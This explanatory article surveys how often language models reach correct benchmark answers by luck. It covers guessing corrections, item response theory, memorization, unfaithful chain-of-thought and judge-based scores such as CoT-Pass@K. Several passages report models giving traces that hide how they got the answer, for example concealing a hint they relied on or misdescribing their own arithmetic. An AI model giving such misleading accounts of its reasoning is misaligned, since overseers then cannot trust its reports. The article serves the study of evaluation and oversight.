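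The formula can be badly wrong when a solver has partial knowledge. Suppose a solver never works out an AQuA answer but can always rule out two of the five options, perhaps because one is negative and another is larger than the total in the question. It guesses among the remaining three and is right 33.3% of the time, or on about 85 of the 254 questions, against the teacher's 87. The formula gives this solver an s of 17% and a lucky share of 50%, almost the same as the teacher's 18% and 48%. The true values are 0% and 100%, because all of the solver's correct answers are guesses. The teacher's accuracy is therefore compatible with having solved dozens of problems or hardly any.

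Another scoring scheme in *Check The Scoreboard* tests what a model can rule out by having it list every wrong option. The model earns credit for the share of the wrong options that it lists, but gets nothing if it lists the right one. Using this scheme changed the ranking of the models more than rewording the ordinary instructions did, so it measures something that accuracy leaves out. But the Llama-3.1 models tended to avoid eliminating options, so a low score may reflect caution as well as a lack of knowledge.

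The formula also assumes that models are equally likely to pick any option when they don't know the answer. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, using 189 models and 31,554 multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option before it wrote any reasoning. Taking account of which wrong option a model preferred roughly doubled the statistical information that a question gave about the model's ability, because weaker and stronger models tend to make different mistakes. Uniform guesses would have added no information. The result covers only immediate answers, and models that reason first, as Ho and colleagues' students did, may err differently.

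Some wrong options are so attractive that a model that falls for them scores below chance. Suppose a price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, and the question asks for the overall change. The answer is a fall of 4%, but a model that cancels the two percentages will choose "no change". On questions like this it scores 0%, while a guesser with five options scores 20% on average. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) proves that, for six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice tests, false beliefs always lead to a lower expected score than complete ignorance.

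Tempting wrong options therefore make the formula underestimate the share of questions a model can solve. A model that solves 10% of the questions, picks a tempting wrong option on 30% and guesses uniformly on the other 60% has an expected accuracy of 22%. The formula gives an s of 2.5%, a quarter of the true figure. If the model picks tempting wrong options often enough, s becomes negative. Ho and colleagues' largest student, when trained on bare answers, scored 15.35% on AQuA, which gives an s of −6%. That score is just within the range expected from uniform guessing, so either bad luck or tempting options could explain it.

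The next table shows how the estimates for AQuA change with c, the success rate on questions that the model can't solve.

| Success rate on unsolved questions | Teacher: questions solved | Teacher: lucky share of correct answers | Student: questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (tempting wrong options) | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| 20% (uniform guessing) | 18% | 48% | 5% |
| 25% (rules out one option) | 12% | 64% | below zero |
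| 33.3% (rules out two options) | 1% | 96% | below zero |

A real model probably rules out options on some questions and picks misleading wrong answers on others. The two errors may partly cancel, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they do, because it gives only one equation for two unknowns, s and c.

### A guessing floor for each question

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, gets more equations by looking at many test-takers and treating each question separately. Its three-parameter model gives the probability that a particular language model answers a particular question correctly:

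P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(t − b))).

Here t is the language model's ability, and the other three quantities describe the question. Its difficulty, b, is on the same scale as ability. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes b. Its guessing floor, c, is the probability that a model with very low ability answers correctly.

On a question with a floor of 0.2, a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, a weak model with an ability of −2 has a 21% chance of answering correctly, barely above the floor. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 60% chance, halfway between the floor and certainty. A strong model with an ability of 3 has a 96% chance.

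The equation is the simple correction with s replaced by the fraction 1/(1 + exp(−a(t − b))), which varies with both the model and the question. The floor also varies, and researchers can estimate it from weak models' results instead of assuming it is one in five. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) notes that a question with a tempting wrong option can have a floor below chance. The floor can also be above chance, for example when two of the options are absurd.

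These estimates need far more data than a single accuracy score. Researchers need a table of right and wrong answers from many models to the same questions. Some of the models must be weak, because strong models' answers provide little information about the floor. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used data from a public leaderboard. For GSM8K, they fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of 3,775 language models on 1,306 questions. They used the results to build a shorter test that chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. With about 70 questions per model, this test estimated ability as accurately as 100 random questions.

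Models with the same accuracy can have different ability estimates. In Li and colleagues' study, two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, but one got an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6 because the first did better on the harder questions. On GSM8K the two measures differed little, with a correlation of 0.99. Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of models more than ten places, but ten places is a small change in a list of thousands.

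The guessing floor itself had a limited benefit. When Li and colleagues left it out, results worsened on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but were mixed on the other four tests, including GSM8K. In Fei and colleagues' data, adding a floor to a model with only difficulty and discrimination parameters raised its accuracy in predicting whether unseen answers were right or wrong from 81.6% to 82.3%.

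The floor is also hard to interpret. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for 11 benchmarks, using a version of the equation that also has a ceiling below 100% for questions that even strong models miss. The average floor was 23.8% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, close to the 25% expected from uniform guessing. It was 15.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, and 14.9% on GSM8K, where blind guessing earns about 1%.

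That last figure can't be a general rate of guessing on GSM8K, because the overall accuracy of Ho and colleagues' largest student was less than half as high. Zhou and colleagues had results from only 12 language models, eight of them strong, so they estimated four properties of each question from at most 12 right-or-wrong marks. One of the four weaker models was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and Qwen2.5 models of that size solve most of GSM8K. With so few weak models, the floor may include ordinary success on easy questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusually high floors on individual questions may occur because models saw those questions in training.

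Other researchers also do not treat the floor as pure guessing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) defines it to include any success that does not depend on knowledge. Li and colleagues list memorization, learned shortcuts and a preference for certain answers among its possible causes. Fei and colleagues add that estimates of the floor are usually unreliable, and their method replaces it with a separate pattern of fallback answers for each language model.

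### From a proportion to particular answers

Even with good estimates of every quantity, these methods give only probabilities for individual answers. In the example with a floor of 0.2, suppose the weak model and the strong model both answer correctly. Dividing the chance of a lucky success by the chance of any success gives a 95% probability that the weak model's answer was a guess, and a 1% probability for the strong model's. These figures come from each model's results on other questions, so they would be the same whether the weak model wrote nonsense or a flawless solution this time.

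The simple correction is even less specific, since it gives every correct answer from the same model the same probability of being lucky. It also doesn't remove the effect of luck from the score. Frary notes that an unusually lucky examinee does just as well relative to others after the correction as before it.

Knowing the proportion of lucky answers is of limited use for training a student on a teacher's traces, because the formula doesn't identify which traces to discard. If the teacher's 48% lucky share on AQuA also held for the training questions, nearly half of the traces that passed Ho and colleagues' answer check would end in a lucky guess.

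## What makes a correct answer lucky

To find out which of a model's correct answers were lucky, a reader has to check each one, usually with only the reasoning trace to go on. If the trace contains a substantive mistake or skips a substantive step but the final answer is still right, the answer is flawed but correct. This classification describes the text of the trace and does not establish how the model reached the answer.

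A correct answer is lucky if the process the model used to reach it would often give wrong answers to equally hard questions of the same kind. The bad solution to the pencil problem is lucky as well as flawed, because the same method fails when the boxes hold a different number of pencils.

"Process" means the method behind one particular answer, not the model. A model that gets 40% of a test right may still have solved some questions by a method that rarely fails. Questions are "of the same kind" if they require the same reasoning, even if they come from different datasets. A model that chooses its answers by sentence length in the Russian Commitment Bank may do well on that test, but its correct answers are lucky because a sentence's length has nothing to do with whether it follows from another text.

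Following a surface cue like this is one way to be right without valid reasoning. A model may also guess blindly, which is luck by any standard, since blind guessing on AQuA fails four times in five. It may remember the answer from its training data. It may make errors that cancel out, make an error that doesn't affect the result, or rely on an unproven assumption that happens to hold. Or it may reason soundly without writing the reasoning down, in which case the answer isn't lucky. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, ask how one can tell whether a person's correct answer reflects understanding or surface associations, and they find that language models sometimes answer questions about everyday situations correctly for the wrong reason.

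### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning. They studied a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which they had trained by rewarding only correct final answers. They collected 680 responses, four to each of 170 problems from mathematics competitions and similar sources. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a list of flaws. Four annotators with mathematical training then read the responses, identified the correct answers with flawed reasoning, and revised the list as they worked.

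The table gives their six categories, counts and examples. The last column adds a similar question on which the same method would fail.

| Flaw | Count | Example | Where the method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by x without checking that x is not 0; the solution is x = 2 | An equation that 0 also solves |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 17/74 |
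| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that n² + n is always even | Whether n² + n + 41 is always prime (it is not at n = 40) |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | After confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | Depends on where the answer came from |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which is true in that problem | A problem that also fixes the length of one side |
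| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | A question that asks for x |

A model can reduce 16/64 to the correct answer, 1/4, by crossing out the 6s. There are 360 fractions below 1 in which the numerator and denominator are two-digit numbers without zeros and the numerator's last digit is the same as the denominator's first. Crossing out the shared digit gives the right value for only four of them (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), so a model that gets 1/4 this way has been very lucky.

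Another of Mang and colleagues' problems moves a point around a plane. In each round, the point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2, and then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds it is at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. Two rounds return any point to where it was, so six do as well, and the answer is (−7, −1). The model did not use this shortcut. It undid the moves one by one but counted each move as a whole round, so it went back two rounds instead of six. It still reached the right point because two is also even. If the question had specified four rounds, the same method would have wrongly given (−7, 3). The correct answer was lucky because, for this end point, the method works only when the number of rounds is a multiple of three.

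A second model, which Mang and colleagues had rewarded for the quality of its reasoning, solved the same problem properly. It showed that two rounds cancel and answered (−7, −1). It then checked its answer by going through all six rounds, but wrote one of the points as (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). This answer also counts as flawed but correct. It was not lucky, because the mistake came after the solution and did not affect it.

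Such slips belong under outcome irrelevance, but Mang and colleagues also put cancelling errors there, such as two miscalculated numbers that add up to the right total. A correct answer reached this way is lucky, since a second mistake will rarely exactly undo the first. Competition problems make some coincidences more likely by asking for a single number that many wrong results also produce. One of their examples asks for the sum of a probability's numerator and denominator. The correct probability is 7/22 and the model calculated 9/20, but both give 29.

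The most common flaw, neglecting preconditions, is often just a gap in a proof. In many school and competition problems, the case that the precondition rules out never comes up, and a solver who skips the check will be right nearly every time. Unverified assumptions vary more in how safe they are. On one problem about two rectangles, four leading models of 2025 all assumed that the points D, E, C and F lie along a line in that order. The question lists them in that order, and question writers usually list points as they appear on the line, so the assumption was fairly safe. Assuming that the best figure is the most symmetrical one is riskier. It holds for the largest triangle with a perimeter of 12, but not if one side must be 5, when the other two should be 3.5 each.

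The count of 131 flaws doesn't give the number of lucky answers, because one response can have several flaws and some flaws come from methods that seldom fail. Finding the number of lucky answers would require trying each method on other questions.

### Remembered answers

Miracle Steps are the hardest to judge, because the trace doesn't show where the answer came from. In one example, the model solves its own equation and gets x = −827, then writes the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. Mang and colleagues suspect that in such cases the training data included the problem and its answer, and that the model writes the answer from memory when it can't derive it.

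A remembered answer counts as lucky under the definition, even though it isn't random, when the model has stored only the answer to that one problem, such as 73. The model may answer that question correctly every time and still be unable to solve the next one. Memory is not luck when it covers the other questions too. A model that has stored the whole multiplication table gets every product in it right, and StrategyQA partly tests recall of facts, such as when Aristotle lived.

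Some models have memorized benchmark questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's scores dropped to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence of memorization, because a model can't normally calculate the answer to a problem without seeing the rest of it. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Mang and colleagues found signs that a later Qwen model, Qwen3-4B, has also seen the MATH problems. Its contamination score was 45.9%, compared with about 14.8% for an older model, Pythia-1.4B.

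### Do 64 candidates show memory?

To test their explanation, Mang and colleagues made their model give a final answer without any working. They used beam search, which tracks the most probable continuations, to list the model's top 64 answers, and checked whether the right one was among them. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the questions, depending on the dataset. The rate was 83% for questions that had led to Miracle Steps and 63% for those that had led to other flawed-but-correct answers. The researchers take the high rate and the 20-point gap as a sign that Miracle Steps come from memory.

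Blind guessing does not explain these rates well. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the four sources, 64 different random guesses out of the 1,000 possible answers would include the right one 6.4% of the time. But a model can do better than that without remembering the answer. If it can tell that the answer is a small whole number, 64 guesses are enough to cover every number from 0 to 63. It may also have worked out part of the answer. Mang and colleagues show 13 of the model's direct guesses for a problem whose answer is 468, and 12 of them are, like 468, multiples of 13. Neither blind guessing nor simple recall of 468 would likely produce such a list.

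The probe also does not control for calculation that the model does without writing it down. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) supply such a control in *The Illusion of Reasoning*. They also forced models to answer at once, but compared the original questions with reworded versions that had new numbers and needed the same steps. On MATH questions that were in its training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct got 49% right without written working, and 31% on the new versions. Memory can account for the 18-point difference, but not for the 31% answered correctly with unfamiliar numbers. On GSM1K, a set of school problems published after the model's training data ended, the scores were almost the same, at 23% and 22%. Lan and colleagues counted only one answer per question. With 64 candidates, a rough or unfinished calculation has many more chances to produce a hit.

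The comparison between 83% and 63% also has problems. Questions that lead to Miracle Steps may have answers that are easier to guess. The groups are also small. Mang and colleagues do not give their sizes, but the annotators found only 21 Miracle Steps. If the 83% is 15 out of 18 questions, for example, its 95% Wilson interval is 61% to 94%, which includes the other group's 63%.

Models also reach correct answers through unjustified steps on problems that they can't have memorized. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for illogical shortcuts in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard university competition. One problem from the 2024 exam asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried one set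 of numbers, which failed, and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1 only, is correct, but one failed example doesn't rule out other solutions. The numbers it tried (1, 2 and 2) also fail in a² + b² = c², which has solutions such as 3, 4 and 5. The 2024 exam took place after the models' training data ended, yet a judge model flagged 17 such shortcuts on it, and the researchers confirmed 14 by hand.

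A hit among 64 candidates therefore shows that a model can get near the answer without written steps, but not how it does so. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link between Miracle Steps and memory is only a correlation, and that easy problems, guessable answers and rough approximation may contribute. Given what Wu and colleagues found, memory is a plausible cause of many Miracle Steps, but the probe can't establish that it produced any single answer.

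### Correct answers with no working

If a model can calculate without writing, a correct answer given without working is not necessarily lucky. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They cut the models' reasoning short at various points and asked for an answer. With no written reasoning, the largest model got around 20% of the English problems right at the first attempt.

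Liu and colleagues then took the problems that each model could solve in this way within ten attempts and changed one number in each. If a model had memorized the answer, it should still give the old one. In English, the models gave the old answer within ten attempts on 27% to 32% of the problems, which overestimates memorization because about a tenth of the edits had left the answer unchanged. When the researchers reworded the problems and kept the numbers, the models still solved 70% to 86% of them. They conclude that the models mostly calculate. This is likely but not certain, because for the changed problems they counted how often the models gave the old answer, not how often they found the new one, so some of the other answers may have been bad guesses.

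On AIME problems, the models could rarely give the right answer before it appeared in their written reasoning. Unwritten calculation is therefore a poor explanation for a correct answer given without written reasoning on a competition problem, though it is a good one on a two-step school problem. This gives the hypothesis that the model remembered the answer more support on AIME than on easier sets.

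### When the written steps are not the real ones

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, those steps may not have produced the answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In post-hoc reasoning, the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that rewarding only correct final answers during training does nothing to prevent either kind.

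*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) includes an example that is hard to classify. A small model, asked for 15% of 80, writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12 and answers 12. Advani treats this as a correct answer from wrong reasoning, because the model used 0.2 instead of 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the written method can't have produced the 12. The model may have made a second error that cancelled the first, which would be luck. It may have retrieved a memorized answer. Or it may have used 0.15 internally and written the wrong number, in which case its process was sound.

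The trace is the same in all three cases, but further questions could separate them, such as 15% of 60 and 15% of 140. A model that correctly answers 9 and 21 while still writing 0.2 calculates well but describes its calculation badly. A model that answers 12 and 28 really is multiplying by 0.2. Advani's scoring method can't make this distinction. Judge models rate each step from 0 to 1, and a trace counts as flawed if its average is below 0.8. In a two-step trace, one partly wrong step can lower the average to 0.75.

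Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the third side as 16, but a few lines later it uses the correct value, 13, in the sum without mentioning the change. The 13 did not come from the written calculation. It may have come from memory, since the 5-12-13 triangle is common in textbooks, or from an unwritten calculation. Either way, the mistake in the trace is not evidence that the model would get other triangles wrong.

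A correct answer reached through an open correction need not be lucky. Mang and colleagues told their judge model not to count a passage such as "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" as an error, and the definition of luck supports them, because the answer rests on the corrected step. If that step and those after it are sound, the method would work on other questions too, even if the model was fortunate to notice its slip. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, started solutions to 100 competition problems with one planted error and had versions of Qwen3-4B continue them. After ordinary training, the model reached the right answer 19% of the time, compared with 41% on problems without a planted error. Training on flawed beginnings raised the 19% to 24%. Poor recovery lowers a model's accuracy, but it doesn't make a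 properly corrected solution lucky. A correct answer can be lucky, though, if the model wavers between several answers and happens to stop at the right one.

A model can also use a sound process but describe it falsely. Barez and colleagues cite research that traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

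A convincing trace can also hide a bad process. Barez and colleagues describe another experiment in which a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit. If the hint had been correct, a reader would have seen a plausible solution with a correct answer. In tests of this type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned using the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can overstate how often models' traces are unfaithful.

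Arcuschin and colleagues found the problem without planting hints. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. The answer is correct and the argument is valid. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, the model wrongly answered no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. If a leaning towards "no" decided the first answer, that answer was lucky, even though its trace contains no error.

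Fifteen models answered 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. The share of pairs with a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of these contradictions could arise without any fixed leaning, because reversing a question may also change which facts a model recalls. But in 18% of the typical model's contradictory pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

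*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the difficulty exactly for chains of a question, an intermediate result and an answer. In stepwise reasoning, the model computes the answer from the intermediate result it has written. In skip-step reasoning, it ignores the intermediate result and computes the answer from the question. When the intermediate result and the answer are both correct, the two kinds of reasoning produce the same text. To tell them apart, one has to change the intermediate result and let the model continue. In the sound solution to the pencil problem, each class gets 24 pencils and lends 4, which leaves 20. If someone changes the 24 to 30, a model that reasons stepwise answers 26, while one that skips the step still answers 20.

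## Checking the written reasoning

Evaluators can test whether a model uses its own steps by changing a number in the middle of a trace, but this takes a separate experiment for every answer. Most instead read the trace, or have another model read it, and count the correct answers that come with faulty reasoning.

### Human annotators

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had people check GSM8K solutions line by line. Each annotator saw the problem, the dataset's own solution and a model's solution, and marked the first line with a major mistake, if there was one. A mistake was major if the line contained an incorrect statement, or if the model would have to undo the line to reach the right solution. Lines before the mark counted as correct, and the marked line and everything after it as incorrect. Annotators therefore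 didn't have to decide whether a line that used an earlier wrong number was correct.

Finding the first major mistake in a solution takes skill. The DeepMind researchers tested 91 candidates on solutions where three of the researchers agreed about that mistake. They accepted the 21 people who got at least three out of four right, and later discarded the training labels from four of them, who disagreed too often with the others.

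Even these annotators found it hard to check the reasoning behind correct answers. On the training solutions, which included many wrong answers, two annotators gave the same verdict on the first mistake 92% of the time. On solutions with correct answers, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole trace was sound. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most of these traces were sound and two people who rarely flag anything will usually agree. Cohen's kappa allows for this with the same formula that corrects a test score for guessing: (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Kappa was 0.915 on the first task and 0.34 on the second. For one model, both annotators found a mistake in 7.9% of the correct-answer traces, but at least one did in 31.7%. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains one clear mistake, while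 the flaws behind a right answer can be subtle.

### Judge models, step scorers and rubrics

A judge model is cheaper. It receives the question, the solution and a prompt describing what to look for. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that required judges to examine every step, ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer, and reply "True" or "False". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter prompt that required the judge to list any error it found, including missing steps and incomplete justifications, even if the final answer was right. A solution with a small gap could therefore pass the first check and fail the second without either judge making a mistake.

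One of Wen and colleagues' examples is an AIME problem about the diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The model assumed the rhombus was a square, which the problem doesn't say, but still gave the right answer, 480. The judge objected to the assumption. A square would give 960, but the model had also put a corner at the wrong coordinates, which halved the result.

To build a step-scoring model, Uesato and colleagues trained a language model to output "correct" or "incorrect" after each line of a solution, using 9,856 labels derived from the human marks. They trained another version without human marks, by labelling every line of a solution according to whether its final answer was right. This version's verdicts matched the human labels more often (85%) than its own training labels did (77%). The researchers suspect that recognizing a good step is easier than working out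 the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other domains, where bad steps lead to right answers more often than in mathematics. On StrategyQA, for example, even a meaningless trace has about an even chance of ending in the right word.

A rubric lists what a good solution to a problem needs, which a judge given only a general prompt has to work out itself. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at their six kinds of flaw. A rubric might require the solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, or to prove a general rule instead of testing a few cases. It also had to allow any valid method. A 4-billion-parameter model then used the question and rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10. This takes one call to the large model per problem, whereas using the large model to score ten 20-step solutions one step at a time would take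 about 200.

### Arithmetic, formal proof and facts

On GSM8K, an ordinary program can recalculate every equation in a trace. It would catch 6 × 12 = 74, but it would pass the bad solution to the pencil problem, because 6 × 4 = 24 and 24 − 4 = 20 are both true. The mistake in that solution was multiplying the number of boxes by the number of pencils on loan.

Formal proof is the strictest check. Someone states the problem as a theorem in a language such as Lean, the model writes a proof in the same language, and a program accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Wang and colleagues note that this rules out correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, but that translating ordinary problems into formal language is a major difficulty. In the pencil problem, for example, 6 × 12 ÷ 3 − 4 = 20 and 6 × 4 − 4 = 20 are both true and easy to prove, but proving them doesn't show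 which one describes the pencils.

A reasoning trace on StrategyQA can be logically valid and still contain a false fact. For example, a model might write that Aristotle died in AD 322, that laptops appeared in the 1980s, and that Aristotle therefore never used one. The conclusion is correct and follows from the stated dates, but Aristotle died in 322 BC. A calculator or proof checker would not catch this error. The same false date would lead to a wrong answer if the model were asked whether Aristotle could have met an early Christian.

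Catching this kind of error requires comparing each claim with a source. StrategyQA comes with Wikipedia paragraphs that people or a judge model can use for this. A judge model that isn't given the paragraphs has to rely on what it learned in training, which may include the same mistake. The dataset also breaks each question into steps, which could serve as a rough rubric.

Judges struggle to spot unsupported claims even when evidence is part of the task. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on research agents, which are models that search for information and write reports. As judges, several leading models were generally better at spotting badly structured uses of search and other tools than unsupported claims. The best overall score for judging reasoning was 45.7%. Judges may do better on StrategyQA traces, which are much shorter than research reports.

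### Scores that combine the answer and the reasoning

Verified accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is right and the trace passes the check. Wang and colleagues, who used human checkers, call it manual accuracy. If A is the final-answer accuracy and f is the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, verified accuracy is A × (1 − f). For example, if a model has 60% accuracy and a tenth of its correct answers have flawed reasoning, its verified accuracy is 54%.

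Verified pass@k applies the same rule to repeated sampling. It is the share of questions on which at least one of k samples has both a right answer and an approved trace. Mang and colleagues call it by this name and use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Wen and colleagues call their version CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought.

Wen and colleagues introduced it to help settle a dispute about training that rewards only correct final answers. On ordinary pass@K, models without this training often catch up with trained ones when K is large. Some researchers concluded that the training adds no new reasoning and only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained models were catching up through lucky answers.

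To calculate the score for one question, they sample G solutions and count C, the number with a right answer, and D, the number with a right answer and an approved trace. Then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K)/(G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K)/(G choose K).

Here "G choose K" is the number of ways to pick K solutions out of G, and "G − D choose K" is the number of ways to pick K solutions that all lack approval. The fraction is therefore the chance that K solutions picked at random all lack approval. The overall score is the average over all questions.

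Suppose a model writes eight solutions. Four have the right answer, and only one of those four has sound reasoning. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight. Six of these pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%. But 21 pairs lack the sound solution, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 21/28, or 25%.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same trace, so Wen and colleagues asked for three verdicts on each one. They reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three. The trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K than the untrained one on two recent AIME exams for every K up to 1,024.

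Judge errors matter more as K grows, because one wrong approval is enough for a question to count as solved. If a judge approves 20% of flawed traces, and a model produces ten lucky answers to a question it can't solve, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, assuming the errors are independent.

### How well the automatic checkers work

Researchers usually report a checker's precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, recall is the share of flawed answers that it flags, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall). Wang and colleagues tested three models as checkers on 453 solutions, and none performed satisfactorily. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024, and two open models with about 70 billion parameters each.

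Purpose-built checkers do better. In Mang and colleagues' comparison, the rubric scorer had an F1 of 0.69, against 0.55 for a small judge with a general prompt and 0.38 for a step-scoring model. They used the best-performing cut-off for both the rubric scorer and the step-scoring model, so those two figures somewhat overstate their performance. Of the solutions the rubric scorer rated 10 out of 10, 17.6% were flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, reached an F1 of 0.90 against human annotators.

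In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that many existing checkers were too critical, catching most flawed solutions but also flagging sound ones for minor issues such as unsimplified fractions. They then trained their own 4-billion-parameter detector. Because a detector that only answers yes or no can be right by luck, like the models it checks, they also made it name the first faulty step and penalized it in proportion to how far its answer was from the correct step. The detector outperformed Qwen3-32B, the larger model that had labelled its training data.

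Results on newer tests vary widely. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) cites balanced F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.60 for the strongest step-scoring models on Hard2Verify, a set of open-ended problems with human labels for every step. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three judges, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, looked for an inserted step that didn't follow from the rest of the trace. All three noticed a problem in 79.8% of cases, but they often located only the general area of the inserted step.

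Judges miss subtler damage more easily. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese and made four damaged copies of each. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, then gave majority verdicts under Wen and colleagues' prompt. The table gives the share of solutions each judge approved.

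| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Wen and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed to a wrong one | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the working had no measurable effect. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether later steps used that number, so some judges may reasonably have treated it as a slip. That doesn't explain the last two rows, where the two larger judges accepted a wrong answer more often when it also appeared throughout the working, even though more of the working was then false. Their verdicts seem to have depended mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

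Asking the same judge again helps little. DeepSeek V4-Flash still approved 90% of the solutions with a changed number when all three verdicts had to be favorable. If the verdicts had been independent, the figure would have been around 80%.

These results make CoT-Pass@K hard to interpret. On average, pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but by only 4.1 points for newer ones. The newer models may reason better, or their traces may simply agree with their answers more often. Some of the remaining gap comes from judges that ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Gemma 4, one of the judges, left between 33% and 54% of its assessments of Qwen3.5 solutions unfinished. Under this judge, the average gap for those models was 5.7 points when they reasoned at length, and up to 93% of that gap disappears if the unfinished assessments count as approvals. Taşaltı and colleagues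 recommend that anyone proposing such a score publish the judge's results on deliberately damaged solutions and report ordinary pass@k alongside the score.

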